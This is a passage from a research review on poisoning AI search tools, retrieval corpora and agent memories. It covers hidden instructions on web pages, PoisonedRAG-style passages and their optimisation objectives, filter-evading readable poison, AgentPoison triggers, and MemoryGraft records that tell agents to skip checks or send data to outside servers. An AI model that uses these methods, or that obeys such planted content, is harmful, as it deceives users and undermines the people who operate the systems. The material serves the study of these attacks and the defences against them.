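A and B are in what economists call a prisoner's dilemma. Each gets more customers by attacking, whatever the other does (60 instead of 40 if the other doesn't attack, 25 instead of 15 if it does). But if both attack, each gets 25 customers instead of the 40 each would have had if neither attacked.

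Nestaas and colleagues looked for the same pattern with four competing products, varying how many of their pages contained hidden instructions, from none to all. They report that a product's owner did better by attacking than by not attacking, on both Bing and Perplexity, but that all the products were recommended less often when every page contained an attack. Claude 3 Opus, the model they used through Perplexity, often refused to recommend anything when it received several conflicting instructions.

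When web pages give an AI search tool conflicting instructions for the same answer, the instructions interfere with each other. Link spammers can avoid this problem because two link farms that exchange links both gain. The interference might discourage sellers in the long run, but it would not discourage somebody who only wants the tool to stop giving useful answers.

### Old spam and full pipelines

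The 2026 experiments included retrieval, and their results are less alarming. For *Unveiling the Resilience of LLM-Enhanced Search Engines against Black-Hat SEO Manipulation*, Chen, Hong and colleagues (2026) collected 1,000 spam pages that ranked in Google's top 50 for particular queries. The pages used older methods such as link farms, keyword stuffing and cloaking. Given the same queries, nine AI search tools kept 99.78% of the pages out of their answers. Most of the filtering happened during retrieval, which stopped 98.2% of the pages that reached that stage.

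One reason is that the tools rewrite queries. When Chen, Hong and colleagues ran the rewritten queries on Google itself, 98.16% no longer brought up the spam page. A spam page aimed at one exact phrase is less likely to appear when the tool searches for another.

The 99.78% figure probably overstates how well AI search resists spam. Every page in the test had already succeeded on Google for that exact query, so almost any other engine would have returned fewer of them, even with no better defence against spam. ChatGPT did not search at all for 75.8% of the queries, in most cases because it treated the bare keywords as a statement. This kept the spam out, but it is not a practical defence.

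Chen, Hong and colleagues then built 450 websites, in nine groups of 50, to compare methods designed for AI search. By chance, each group would make up about 11% of the sites the tools returned. Sites with short, separate blocks of text made up 28% of the results on Perplexity and 65% on GPT Researcher, an open-source tool. Sites stuffed with likely rewordings of the query also did well. The prompts restricted each search to the researchers' own domain, so these sites competed only with one another. The test shows which methods work better than others, but not how often any would beat an honest page.

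In *Can It Reach the Generator?*, Yin, Wang and colleagues (2026) followed altered pages through every stage of a shopping assistant built on Amazon product listings. The retriever passed ten products to a reranker, which passed five to a language model, which recommended three. The researchers altered the product that normally came tenth after reranking. In the table, "frozen retrieval" means they guaranteed the altered product a place among the ten, and success means the model recommended it. The figures are percentages, averaged over two retrievers.

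| Attack | Altered product retrieved in full pipeline | Success with frozen retrieval | Success in full pipeline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed order to the model | 59 | 44 | 15 |
| Pfrommer and colleagues' method | 88 | 57 | 40 |
| Model-written text in the style of a review | 92 | 55 | 47 |
| Model-written text giving reasons | 95 | 50 | 54 |
| Three methods that compute strings from a model's weights | 71–77 | 1–2 | 1–2 |

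The fixed order lost most of its effect because it made the listing match the query less closely, so the retriever often dropped the product. The text giving reasons did slightly better in the full pipeline than with frozen retrieval because it repeated the user's query several times, which raised its retrieval score. Yin and colleagues stress that the computed strings fail in a realistic pipeline, but the strings had barely worked with frozen retrieval either, so the earlier stages explain little of their failure.

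Attacks that succeed about half the time are still a serious problem for a shop. Yin and colleagues think detection can help. Three ready-made filters missed almost all attacks of the two most successful types, but a small filter they trained on attacks against 104 queries caught nearly all attacks of the same seven types on new queries. When one listing in ten was an attack, about 29% of the trained filter's alarms were false. With the same error rates, most of its alarms would be false if only one listing in a hundred were an attack.

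These results all come from one eight-billion-parameter model and from listings without customer ratings or sales figures, which would be harder for a seller to fake. The percentages could be quite different in a real shop.

### The hot-dog champion and Google's spam policy

In 2026 the BBC journalist Thomas Germain tried the attack on live products by publishing a page on a personal website that named Germain the best technology journalist at eating hot dogs. The attack took 20 minutes, according to Germain's article *I hacked ChatGPT and Google's AI*. The page cited a recent contest in South Dakota, and the site got little traffic, according to Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*. Within 24 hours ChatGPT, Google's Gemini app and AI Overviews were all repeating the claim, but Anthropic's Claude did not repeat it.

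The page contained no hidden instructions and needed no links from trusted sites. It also had almost no competition. Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything* reports that Google's data showed a flat line for searches on the subject, and Search Engine Journal's *The AI Slop Loop* acknowledges that very few people would ever ask the question. The hoax therefore does not show that one page could change the answer to a popular question, such as one about mortgages.

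The BBC reported similar tactics in medical supplements and retirement finance, where a false answer could do harm. Ticong (2026), in *Google’s AI Search Can Be Tricked by Fake Web Pages*, describes Google's response that May. Google's definition of spam now includes attempts to manipulate the AI-written responses in its search results, though the company describes the new wording as a clarification of rules it already enforced. Google penalizes these attempts as it does other spam, with a lower ranking or removal.

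Google already banned hidden text, so the new wording matters most for visible pages like Germain's. It may be hard to enforce because reviewers have to judge why somebody wrote a page. The policy covers only Google's search, so a page that Google removes could still reach an AI tool that uses another index.

### An invented concept on ten AI search tools

Liu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations*, ran a more systematic test on ten live AI search tools, four mainly for the English-language web and six mainly for the Chinese-language web. They first recorded which websites the tools cited. Citations were most concentrated on Baidu's Wenxin, where 20 sites received 70.8% of them. Many frequently cited sites let anyone post. Of the 22 publishing platforms the researchers tried, 15 posed only low or moderate obstacles to a new account.

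In April 2026 they published 27 articles on nine such platforms, covering an invented concept, an invented product and an opinion on an existing subject. Each article contained distinctive phrases or figures, so that the researchers could recognise its content in an answer even without a citation. They then questioned all ten tools for a week.

| Subject | Tools that cited an article | Answers citing an article | Answers repeating a distinctive detail |
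|---|---|---|---|
| Invented concept | 8 of 10 | 62.9% | 32.2% |
| Invented product | 3 of 10 | 36.4% | 4.7% |
| Opinion | 3 of 10 | 18.8% | 3.5% |

The percentages count only answers a tool gave from the day it first cited an article on that subject. Over all 1,004 answers, 17.5% cited an article and 7.5% repeated a distinctive detail. Southern (2026), in *AI Search Tools Cited A Made-Up Concept Within A Week, Paper Finds*, pointed out that the four English-language tools (ChatGPT, Google's AI search, Grok and Perplexity) all cited the concept, but only Perplexity cited the opinion and none cited the product.

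The product was as fictitious as the concept, so inventing something new is not enough. Only the planted articles could answer questions about what the concept was, whereas the product questions were about what to buy for a given purpose and presumably brought up many pages about real products.

Liu and colleagues also found that the choice of website mattered a great deal. When they compared matching articles on obscure subjects, those on sites that the tools often cited appeared sooner than those elsewhere. Within a week, the tools had cited none of the forty posts on a self-hosted blog. A single page on Germain's personal site did much better, but the site already existed and the question was exceptionally obscure.

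This kind of publishing is also for sale. Liu and colleagues paid a marketing firm $14 to promote an invented research topic. The firm produced 13 posts, and one AI search tool cited its material within an hour. This was a single purchase, so it shows that the service exists but not how often it works.

### One sentence on a Reddit page

If a frequently used page accepts comments, an attacker can post there instead of creating a new page. Chen, Hong and colleagues found that most AI search tools favour well-known websites, which keeps out a lot of spam but makes a comment on such a site more valuable to an attacker. The Cornell Tech study tested this attack on deep-research agents, which run many searches on a question and write a long report with citations.

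The researchers asked three open-source agents 176 questions on 11 topics. Sites with user-generated content, such as Reddit, Wikipedia and YouTube, supplied 17–23% of the pages that the agents retrieved. The agents often retrieved the same pages for different questions, and one retrieved the same YouTube video for all 11 questions in a group comparing products. An attacker who finds such a page doesn't have to guess how users will word their questions.

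The researchers intercepted search results and added about a dozen words to the summary of one page, to avoid putting falsehoods on the live web. In one test, a sentence added to the summary of a Reddit post led an agent to recommend a nonexistent Mexican restaurant in Austin. The altered summary reached the agent in 57–76% of runs, and when it did, 38–51% of reports mentioned the attacker's choice. If the two ranges describe the same runs, the overall rate was between 22% and 39%. The rate was still 30–53% when the agents received the full Reddit thread, of which the planted text made up at most 4%.

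The interception skips two steps, since a real attacker would have to get the comment past moderators and the search engine might not choose it for the summary. However, after early publicity for the study, a Reddit forum on medical supplements found that it was under attack and changed its moderation. In a simulated attack on 460 risky questions about supplements, altering one page led agents to recommend a fake compound 10% of the time.

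Removing all user-generated content stopped the attack but made the reports worse. Simple checks for unusual text in the retrieved material or the finished report did not reliably detect the attack.

### Thinly covered questions and new kinds of harmful request

The hot-dog page and the invented concept both filled a data void, a search for which little or no reliable material exists. Guerra and colleagues created 56 data voids. Some used new terms, such as "algorithmic sanctuary zones", and others used outdated terms, odd names for familiar ideas, recent events or conspiracy theories. They published one page for each and questioned ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity's Sonar Pro in neutral, excited and sceptical tones.

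The planted page appeared in 31% of the tests, usually as a citation. The rate was 42.3% for the 41 pages on an established website or submitted to Google by hand, so the other 15, which the researchers left for search engines to discover, must almost never have appeared. Sceptical wording made little difference. Only 26.8% of the planted material that the models cited or used came with a warning.

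All the questions contained the attacker's terms or claims, so the rates apply only to people who have already come across them. Guerra and colleagues also wrote one page that tied an absurd claim to a heavily covered news story, and it succeeded in only 11.1% of its tests. A single page is weak evidence, but its result is consistent with the others.

By analogy, a safety pool has a void wherever it holds few examples of some kind of harmful request. If a system retrieves four demonstrations and the pool has four refusals scoring above 0.90 for a familiar request, a planted example of compliance that scores 0.85 never reaches the model. For a new kind of request, the closest refusals might score only 0.60, and the same planted example would come first.

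None of these web studies tested a safety pool, and the analogy is imperfect. A model knows nothing about an invented supplement, whereas safety training may still lead it to refuse a harmful request that the pool does not cover. An outsider may also find it harder to write to the pool than to publish a web page. But the web attacker needs other people to search for the right words, and an attacker who also writes the query does not.

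## PoisonedRAG and later experiments in poisoning a retrieval corpus

An attacker who cannot predict what users will ask might look for text that a retriever returns for almost any question. Zhong, Huang and colleagues showed in *Poisoning Retrieval Corpora by Injecting Adversarial Passages* (2023) that such text exists for several widely used retrievers. Later researchers mostly tried to produce a specific wrong answer to a specific question, and found that this took much less skill.

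### Adversarial passages

An adversarial passage is text that an attacker has optimised to fool a retriever. Zhong and colleagues took a set of training questions Q and searched for the passage a with the highest average similarity to them:

a = argmax over a′ of (1/|Q|) Σ E_q(qᵢ) · E_p(a′)

E_q embeds questions, E_p embeds passages, and the dot stands for the dot product, which is cosine similarity without dividing by the vectors' lengths. The average of these products equals the dot product of the passage's embedding with the average question embedding, so the attack in effect aims one passage at that average.

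Scoring passages by dot product, without dividing by the lengths of the vectors, helps the attacker. Suppose two questions have the embeddings (1, 0) and (0, 1). A legitimate passage at (0.8, 0.6) scores 0.8 on the first question and 0.6 on the second, while a planted passage at (3, 3) scores 3 on both. Under cosine similarity, the planted passage would score only 0.71 on each question and would rank below the legitimate passage on the first.

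The search starts with 50 tokens of ordinary text. At each of 5,000 steps, the program picks one token at random and uses the retriever's gradients, which measure how the score responds to small changes, to estimate which replacement would raise the average score most. To make several passages, the program groups similar questions and optimises one passage for each group.

The main test used Natural Questions, a dataset of real Google searches with a corpus of 2.7 million Wikipedia passages. The table shows the percentage of new questions for which at least one planted passage ranked in the top 20.

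| Retriever | 1 passage | 10 passages | 50 passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever | 84.2 | 98.1 | 99.4 |
| Contriever, further trained on web searches | 0.5 | 52.5 | 80.9 |
| ANCE | 1.0 | 14.7 | 34.3 |
| DPR, trained on several datasets | 0.0 | 10.6 | 28.3 |
| DPR, trained on Natural Questions | 0.0 | 3.8 | 18.8 |

The original Contriever was trained only on unlabelled text. The other retrievers in the table were also trained on questions matched with relevant passages, which made them harder to attack. But 500 planted passages, less than 0.02% of the corpus, reached the top 20 results for at least half the questions on every retriever.

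The passages also worked on subjects that the attacker had not prepared for. Zhong and colleagues added the 50 passages they had made for Contriever to eight other collections. In a financial collection, a planted passage reached the top 20 results for 94.1% of questions, and the lowest figure for any collection was 69.6%.

The attack requires the weights of the exact retriever, since passages made for one retriever worked less than 0.5% of the time on a close relative and never on retrievers from other families. It also never worked against BM25, a word-matching formula. The passages are mostly gibberish, and the experiment measured only whether the retriever returned them. PoisonedRAG later tested such text with a language model. The text filled 99% of the places in the top five results, but the model gave the attacker's answer only 1% of the time.

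### PoisonedRAG's two conditions

Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *PoisonedRAG*, started from a chosen question Q and a chosen wrong answer R. Let D be the stored collection, Γ the set of planted texts and P one of them. The attack needs two things:

P ∈ Top_k(Q; D ∪ Γ) (the retrieval condition)

LLM(Q; P) = R (the generation condition)

P meets the retrieval condition if it is among the k texts that the retriever returns for Q. It meets the generation condition if the model answers R when P is its only context. An attacker can check the generation condition in advance with any language model, without access to the system under attack.

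The two conditions can conflict. A copy of the question matches it well but contains no answer, while a passage full of false claims may not resemble the question closely enough for the retriever to return it. Zou and colleagues therefore joined two pieces of text, P = S ⊕ I. They had GPT-4 write I, about 30 words leading a reader to conclude R, and try again if a test model did not give R, which took about two tries on average.

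S gets the text retrieved. An attacker who does not know the retriever simply sets S = Q, on the reasoning that nothing resembles the question more than the question itself. An attacker who has the retriever's weights can optimise S:

S = argmax over S′ of Sim(f_Q(Q), f_T(S′ ⊕ I))

Here f_Q and f_T are the question and text encoders. This method is the same as Zhong and colleagues', except that it uses one question instead of many and keeps the false passage attached throughout.

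Zou and colleagues tested the pieces separately, planting five texts per question in a system that retrieves five. In each cell of the table, the first figure is the percentage of retrieved texts that were planted, and the second is the attack success rate.

| Planted text | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | MS MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| The question alone (S) | 100 / 3 | 100 / 6 | 100 / 2 |
| The false passage alone (I) | 48 / 69 | 99 / 100 | 36 / 57 |
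| Both (S ⊕ I) | 96 / 97 | 100 / 99 | 89 / 91 |

In the top row, retrieval alone achieves almost nothing. In the middle row, results vary by dataset. On HotpotQA, whose questions combine several facts, the false passage was already similar enough to the question that it did not need the extra piece. On the other two datasets, the passage often failed to reach the model, so the attack's success rate was lower.

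### Five texts among millions

The three corpora held 2,681,468, 5,233,329 and 8,841,823 texts, so the attacker added only about two texts per million in the corpus for each Natural Questions question. The attack's success rate was also 94–100% on a corpus of 21 million Wikipedia passages. Millions of irrelevant texts gave no protection, just as the soup recipes gave none in the invented pool.

Knowing the retriever did not make the attack more successful. Text optimised for the retriever raised the attacker's share of the top five results from 96% to 100% on Natural Questions and from 89% to 94% on MS MARCO. But the attack's success rate stayed at 97% on Natural Questions, and fell from 91% to 90% on MS MARCO and from 99% to 94% on HotpotQA. Zou and colleagues suspect that the optimisation slightly garbles the text, and that a plain copy of the question also helps persuade the model. Keeping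 the retriever secret therefore offers an operator little protection once an attacker knows the question.

The number of planted texts matters more. On Natural Questions, the model gave the attacker's answer 48% of the time when one of the five texts it read was planted, 76% of the time when two were, and every time when all five were. Retrieving more texts weakens the attack only gradually. On HotpotQA, the attack still succeeded 41% of the time with five planted texts among 50.

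The attack is also hard to notice by testing the system on ordinary questions. Of 1,000 questions that the attacker had not targeted, only 0.3% retrieved a planted text, and none of the answers changed.

Zou and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the attacker's answer appeared anywhere in the response, which slightly overstates success. GPT-4 sometimes wrote the false passages as stories about an alternate universe. The model under attack then replied that John Williams composed *The Phantom of the Opera* in that universe and Andrew Lloyd Webber composed it in this one, which counted as a success because the reply included the attacker's answer. For attacks on GPT-4 using Natural Questions, human judges put the success rate at 92%, compared with 97% under the automatic measure.

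*POISONCRAFT* (2025) raises a more serious objection, that it is highly unrealistic to assume an attacker knows the user's exact question. Tests by Zou and colleagues partly answer this. After planting the texts, they had GPT-4 reword each question, and success fell only from 97% to 87% on Natural Questions and from 91% to 79% on MS MARCO. The attacker therefore doesn't have to anticipate the question's wording, but anticipating the question itself is still a real obstacle unless the attacker is also the one asking.

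These figures are out of date. Most of them came from PaLM 2, a Google model that is no longer available, and the system had no reranker. Later researchers reran PoisonedRAG under other conditions and got much lower numbers.

### When honest texts compete

*Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhang, Xin and colleagues, 2025) compared 13 attacks and 7 defences on five question-answering datasets. With GPT-4o-mini as the model, PoisonedRAG's false passages succeeded 62% of the time on Natural Questions and 65–91% of the time on the other four datasets. A planted command to give the wrong answer succeeded 94% of the time on Natural Questions. Zou and colleagues had found PoisonedRAG more successful than such a command, perhaps because their version of the command was less similar to the question.

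Zhang and colleagues then had GPT-4o-mini write 5 or 30 texts supporting the correct answer to each target question, and added them to the corpus to compete with the poisoned texts. The table shows attack success rates on Natural Questions as percentages. CorruptRAG comes from *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025). Each of its texts is designed to work even if it is the only one planted.

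| Attack | Original corpus | 5 honest texts added | 30 honest texts added |
|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG, retriever unknown | 62 | 11 | 3 |
| PoisonedRAG, retriever known | 64 | 15 | 5 |
| CorruptRAG, stronger version | 88 | 50 | 20 |
| Planted command to refuse to answer | 85 | 3 | 2 |

The honest texts in this seemingly easy defence had a large advantage, because Zhang and colleagues put the exact target question at the front of each one, as PoisonedRAG does with its planted texts. If the retriever favoured neither kind, five planted texts among ten would fill 50% of the top places, and five among 35 would fill 14%. The measured shares for PoisonedRAG were 48% and 19%. The defence therefore worked roughly by outnumbering the planted texts, and the defender had to know which questions to add honest texts for.

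Displacement explains only part of the fall. With five honest texts added, the model still read two or three planted ones on average, yet PoisonedRAG succeeded only 11% of the time. Zou and colleagues had reached 76% with two planted texts out of five. The experiments used different models, but the other retrieved texts also differed. In the original corpus, most questions retrieved only one text with the correct answer, so little contradicted the planted texts. CorruptRAG's texts made up a slightly smaller share of the top five, 40%, but the attack held up better. Its texts mention both the correct answer and the attacker's, which may prepare the model for the contradiction.

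Six of the seven defences worked less well against PoisonedRAG than adding five honest texts per question. On the original Natural Questions corpus, PoisonedRAG's success rate was 62% when the question was reworded and 60% with a filter for odd-looking text. RobustRAG, which answers from each retrieved text separately and combines the results, cut it to 31%. The exception was TrustRAG, which looks for suspicious clusters of similar texts and then resolves conflicts between the rest. It cut the success rate to 5%, but the attacked system then answered only 68% of the questions correctly, compared with 82% with no attack or defence.

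Claude resisted false passages markedly better than the other models in the comparison. Systems that skip retrieval when the model already seems to know the answer were harder to poison, because poisoned text has no effect unless the system retrieves it. Zhang and colleagues also found that attacks were less effective in conversations, where the system rewrites each question using the earlier turns.

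### Splitting and reranking

Most of these experiments stored each planted text whole and passed the retriever's results straight to the model. *When Poison Fails After Retrieval* added two steps that many working systems use, splitting documents into pieces and reranking the results. The figures below are success rates on Natural Questions with GPT-4o.

| Attack | Retriever only | Splitting and reranking added |
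|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG, retriever unknown | 88.2 | 13.3 |
| RAG Paradox | 90.2 | 15.1 |
| Joint-GCG | 94.3 | 32.2 |
| CRCP, the paper's own attack | 92.8 | 92.2 |

To measure the damage from splitting, the paper divides the score of a document's best piece by the score of the whole document:

retention = max over pieces c of s(q, c) / s(q, D)

Retention is the score of a planted document's best piece divided by the score of the whole document. PoisonedRAG's median retention was 0.32 with pieces of 128 characters. Pieces with a retention below about 0.70 rarely survived reranking.

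The size of the overall fall is a little surprising because PoisonedRAG's original texts are about 40 words long, and a 512-character piece, the largest size in the study, would usually hold a whole text. At that size, reranking or longer planted documents would have to explain most of the fall. Reranking is a plausible cause because, according to the paper, rerankers favour coherent passages that answer the question over passages that merely score well on similarity.

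CRCP stands for chunk-aware and rerank-consistent poisoning. It tries to get past every stage at once by maximising

λ₁ L_ret + λ₂ L_rr + λ₃ L_coh − λ₄ L_boundary

L_ret is the retriever's score and L_rr is a reranker's score. L_coh measures how closely the words in each piece fit the question. L_boundary measures how much the score changes when the cut between pieces moves. It is subtracted to favour text that works wherever the system cuts it. In practice, each piece has to make sense and answer the question by itself. The attacker needs the target question and, for the full method, public models of the same type as the victim's retriever and reranker.

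When the attack optimised only the retriever's score, success on Natural Questions fell from 92% to 14%, about the same as PoisonedRAG. Removing only the reranker term lowered it to 56%, and removing only the coherence term lowered it to 43%. The paper's discussion calls the reranker term the most important, but removing the coherence term reduced success more. Splitting documents into smaller pieces weakened the attack, but with 128-character pieces it still succeeded 80–85% of the time on Natural Questions, or 70–76% when the system embedded the whole document before dividing it.

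CRCP also did much better against TrustRAG, succeeding 69% of the time on Natural Questions with GPT-4o. The set-ups differ too much for a direct comparison with PoisonedRAG's 5%, but some of the gap is clearly because TrustRAG looks for clusters, and CRCP can succeed when only one planted passage reaches the model.

Splitting and reranking stop attackers who have not planned for them, but are much less reliable against those who have. The same has been true of most web search filters. The adapted attack requires some knowledge of the pipeline and much more computation than pasting a question in front of a false claim.

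### Readable text

An attacker also has to get the text past whoever looks after the collection. The usual automatic check is perplexity, which measures how badly a language model predicts a text:

PPL(d) = exp(−(1/n) Σ log P(wᵢ | w₁ … wᵢ₋₁))

A perplexity of 28 means that the model's prediction of the next token is, on average, about as uncertain as a choice among 28 equally likely tokens. Gibberish has a far higher perplexity than ordinary prose.

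In *RAGPart & RAGMask*, Pathmanathan, Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues (2025) found that perplexity filters catch text made with gradients but miss readable poison, including a passage with the question pasted in. Zou and colleagues had found much the same. The filters flag unusual text, and a normal question followed by normal GPT-4 prose is not unusual. A human editor might still notice that an encyclopaedia article opens with a search query.

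Qian (2026), in *SilentRetrieval*, tried to remove that clue as well. The attack begins with the honest passage that ranks first for the question and edits up to three tokens at a time to maximise

sim(E(q), E(d)) − λ max(0, PPL(d) − τ)

with λ = 0.1 and τ = 50, roughly the level that 95% of honest passages stay under. Below 50 there is no penalty. A passage with a perplexity of 60 loses a full point, which on the cosine scale is the whole distance between an unrelated text and a perfect match. A language model then adds a sentence with the false claim in the style of the passage.

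Qian planted one document per question in a corpus of 361,000 passages and had GPT-4 judge whether the response endorsed the false answer. SilentRetrieval succeeded 57.5% of the time with an average perplexity of 32.4, compared with 28.4 for honest text. Joint-GCG succeeded 62.8% of the time, but Qian puts the perplexity of such attacks above 150, high enough for a simple filter to catch them. An attacker who uses SilentRetrieval therefore gives up about five percentage points of success for more readable text, which seems worthwhile.

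PoisonedRAG succeeded 48.2% of the time in the same test, about half its original rate. This rate is close to the 48% that Zou and colleagues measured when only one of five retrieved texts was malicious, although the models and the way of judging success also differed.

In a small study, reviewers rated 78% of SilentRetrieval's passages as likely to pass review, compared with 12% of Zhong and colleagues' passages. People in a larger study still flagged SilentRetrieval's readable passages somewhat more often than unpoisoned ones, though the difference could be due to chance. A combination of defences, including reranking and having the model read each passage separately, cut the attack's success rate to 25.6% but made the system six times slower.

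RAGMask, by Pathmanathan and colleagues, looks for tampering by hiding a few tokens of a retrieved document at a time and recomputing the document's similarity to the question. If hiding one short stretch makes the score drop sharply, that stretch was probably there to get the document retrieved, so RAGMask leaves it out and ranks the documents again. This suits an article containing a sentence an attacker has inserted, but it suits demonstrations poorly, because a legitimate demonstration also owes most of its score to one stretch, the stored request.

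### From a wrong fact to an unsafe act

Nearly all of this research counts an attack as successful when a system gets a fact wrong. *GuardRAG*, a defence published in October 2026, still checks whether the response contains the attacker's incorrect answer. *RAGuard* covers only planted falsehoods. Zou and colleagues set jailbreaking aside as a separate goal.

The retrieval condition applies to safety pools with little change. The starting pool that Chen and colleagues built for Safety Context Retrieval is about a fiftieth the size of the Natural Questions corpus. PoisonedRAG's results suggest that an attacker who could write to such a pool and knew the request could easily get an entry retrieved.

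Much less is known about the generation condition. The prompts in PoisonedRAG and in Zhang and colleagues' benchmark instructed the model to answer from the retrieved text, and the model had no training to resist a wrong release date or composer. In a safety system, the prompt and the safety training both encourage safe behaviour. A wrong fact also takes only a word or two, whereas a harmful answer usually has to be long and accurate to be useful. A 97% success rate for wrong facts is therefore not a reliable estimate of unsafe compliance, and probably overstates it considerably for a well-trained model. How much resistance safety training provides is uncertain, since *RAG LLMs are Not Safer* (2025) found that even harmless retrieved documents can lead a safe model to produce unsafe text.

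One of the factual experiments comes closer to what a safety system does. Zou and colleagues attacked a fact-checking task in which the model reads retrieved text and decides whether it supports or refutes a claim. Planted texts produced the verdict the attacker wanted for 97% of the target claims. A safety classifier with a library of examples also turns retrieved text into a verdict, though its training may influence that verdict more strongly.

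A planted command to refuse made GPT-4o-mini decline to answer 85% of the questions in the Natural Questions dataset. This is a form of over-refusal, and safety training does not protect the user from it. One attack in the benchmark, BadRAG, is designed to trigger the model's safety training with text that makes an innocent question look dangerous, but it succeeded on at most 35% of questions in any dataset. A prompt that told the model to reason about which texts were useful cut the planted command's success rate from 85% to 7%, so a fairly simple defence may work against the cruder attacks.

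Experiments that deliberately poison a pool of safety examples are very rare. The clearest is the test of *Membrane*'s memory by Choi and colleagues, in which planted entries barely increased the number of harmful requests that got through. This result is encouraging, but the system rarely retrieved the planted entries. When the attacker worked through the feedback loop, it retrieved them only 2.3–7.5% of the time, and a checking model then discarded 33–40% of those. Even entries written directly into the memory appeared in fewer than one retrieval in ten. By comparison, PoisonedRAG's texts filled 96% of the available places on Natural Questions. The *Membrane* test therefore provides good evidence about that system's retrieval, but little about how its guard would handle an entry made to match the attacker's own request.

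Most experiments on agents' memories target how an agent uses its tools. No published experiment appears to have planted compliant answers in a pool like Chen and colleagues' and then measured how often the model followed them, though this would not be difficult to do.

For now, the most useful result for operators may be that PoisonedRAG mostly failed on corpora enlarged with competing honest texts. A pool with several differently worded refusals for each likely request resembles those corpora. Zhang and colleagues' honest texts were artificial because they opened with the request, but safety examples normally have that form. Unusual requests are again the weak point, because for them the pool would be closer to the original corpora, before the honest texts were added.

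An attacker can copy a request into an example pool without disguising it, but the response is harder to hide. If the pool should contain only refusals, a program can flag any other response, however fluent. Han's pool mixes refusals with ordinary helpful answers, so the program would have to decide whether each stored request should get help, which is the judgement the examples were supposed to supply.

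## MemoryGraft and agents that copy poisoned records of past success

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task in steps, using tools such as a web browser or a program that runs code. Many agents write their own example pools and usually decide what to keep based on whether a task succeeded. According to *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026), the agent Voyager collects programs that worked, ExpeL extracts general lessons, and Agent Workflow Memory turns past tasks into routines.

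Srivastava and He (2025), in *MemoryGraft*, describe the simplest version. For a new request q, the agent retrieves similar past requests with the steps it took for each, and uses them as demonstrations. It then produces steps R for the new request. If it judges the result a success, it adds the pair to its memory M:

M ← M ∪ {(q, R)}

Nobody reviews the addition. A web page or file that the agent reads during a task can influence R, which can then become an example for later tasks. Outside content can therefore reach the pool without anyone breaking in.

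A bad record can do lasting damage even without an attacker. *Hippo* (2026) describes an agent that had to find a user's software repositories with more than 100 stars. The correct answer was "N/A". The program that wrote the agent's lessons had access to this answer, and it stored advice to return "N/A" if no repository passed the threshold. The agent retrieved this advice for three related tasks that did have answers, returned "N/A" for each and failed all 24 attempts. After the researchers changed how the program wrote lessons, the agent succeeded in all 24.

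### AgentPoison and its trigger

Earlier attacks on agent memory needed more access. In *AgentPoison* (2024), Chen, Xiang and colleagues assumed an attacker who can write a few records directly to the memory. Each record pairs a harmful action with an ordinary request that contains a short trigger phrase. When a later request contains the trigger, the agent retrieves the planted records and tends to copy the action.

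The attacker needs a trigger x that gives very different requests similar embeddings, far from those of ordinary requests. A search program looks for one that minimises

L_uni(x) + λ L_cpt(x)

L_uni is the negative of the average distance between triggered requests and clusters of ordinary ones, so lowering it moves the triggered requests away from those clusters. L_cpt is the triggered requests' average distance from their own centre, so lowering it packs them together. Two constraints keep the trigger readable and make the harmful action likely.

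Chen, Xiang and colleagues planted 20 records among 23,000 in a driving agent, 4 among 10,000 in a question-answering agent and 2 among 700 in a health-records agent. On average, the agents retrieved only planted records in 81.2% of tests, and the attack had its intended final effect, such as a collision, in 62.6%. Accuracy on requests without the trigger fell by less than one percentage point.

The 62.6% figure is the less reliable of the two. In one Llama 3 set-up of the health-records agent, the model chose the harmful action in only 7.7% of the cases where it received planted records, yet the final effect occurred in 68.9% of tests. Some of those effects were probably ordinary failures, since that agent got only a third of requests right without any attack.

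AgentPoison's trigger suits an attacker who also sends the later request, which supports the earlier inference that Safety Context Retrieval would be most vulnerable to such an attacker. MINJA plants records through queries alone, without direct write access. *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?* (2026) gives its success rate as 76.8%.

### What MemoryGraft planted and what it measured

MemoryGraft, published in December 2025, works without direct write access or a trigger. The attacker supplies a documentation file, such as a software project's README, containing code that the agent runs. The code creates a set of records and saves them where later sessions will look for past experience. Most of the records contain sensible advice on data analysis. A few contain advice to take shortcuts, such as marking a skipped check as passed or sending data to an outside server, and are labeled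 "validated" and "safe". The agent never performed any of the tasks recorded as successes.

Srivastava and He tested MemoryGraft on DataInterpreter, a data-analysis agent in the MetaGPT framework, running on GPT-4o. Of the 110 records in the agent's memory, 10 were planted shortcuts. For each request, the agent retrieved the three best matches by BM25 and the three best by embedding and used them all, so a planted record only had to rank in the top three on one measure.

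They then sent 12 requests and calculated the poisoned retrieval proportion:

PRP = Σ pᵢ / Σ tᵢ

Here tᵢ is the number of records retrieved for request i, and pᵢ is the number of those that were planted. The agent retrieved 48 records in total, 23 of them planted, which gives 47.9%. Planted records made up about five times as large a share of the results as of the memory.

The study measured only retrieval. Srivastava and He write that the agent adopted the unsafe shortcuts, but they report no count of harmful actions. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) cites MemoryGraft as showing that planted records can silently replace an agent's behaviour, which is a stronger claim than the retrieval measurements support.

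The test requests also favoured the attack. Seven of the 12 openly asked for a shortcut, such as skipping validation or uploading data without approval, and the other five asked for something quick or fast, so they understandably matched records about doing the same jobs quickly. An agent with an empty memory might also skip validation if a user told it to. The 10 bad records competed only with 100 sensible ones, which the attacker's file also supplied. The proportion would probably be much lower for neutral requests to an agent with thousands of records of its own.

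An attacker whose code the agent will run can already do a lot of damage immediately. Poisoned records in memory prolong the attack, because they can affect later sessions, and other users who share the memory, until somebody deletes them.

### Real successes that produce a bad skill

An operator could catch fake successes by checking whether the tasks took place. *SkillPoison* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) evades this check by using real successes. It attacks agents that condense several successful tasks into a skill, a written procedure for later use. The attacker chooses which successes the agent learns from and attaches notes to them, but cannot change what the agent did or whether the result passed its checks.

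The attacker aims to turn a behaviour that is right in some situations into a skill that the agent also applies where it is wrong. Suppose an agent rightly skips a confirmation step when working on test data. After enough of these successes, it might form a skill that skips the step everywhere.

SkillPoison first selects successful tasks in which the behaviour occurs naturally and strongly affects the output. For each task, a language model then writes a note crediting the success to that behaviour. Finally, the attacker picks examples from several kinds of task, so that the behaviour looks like the common cause of success.

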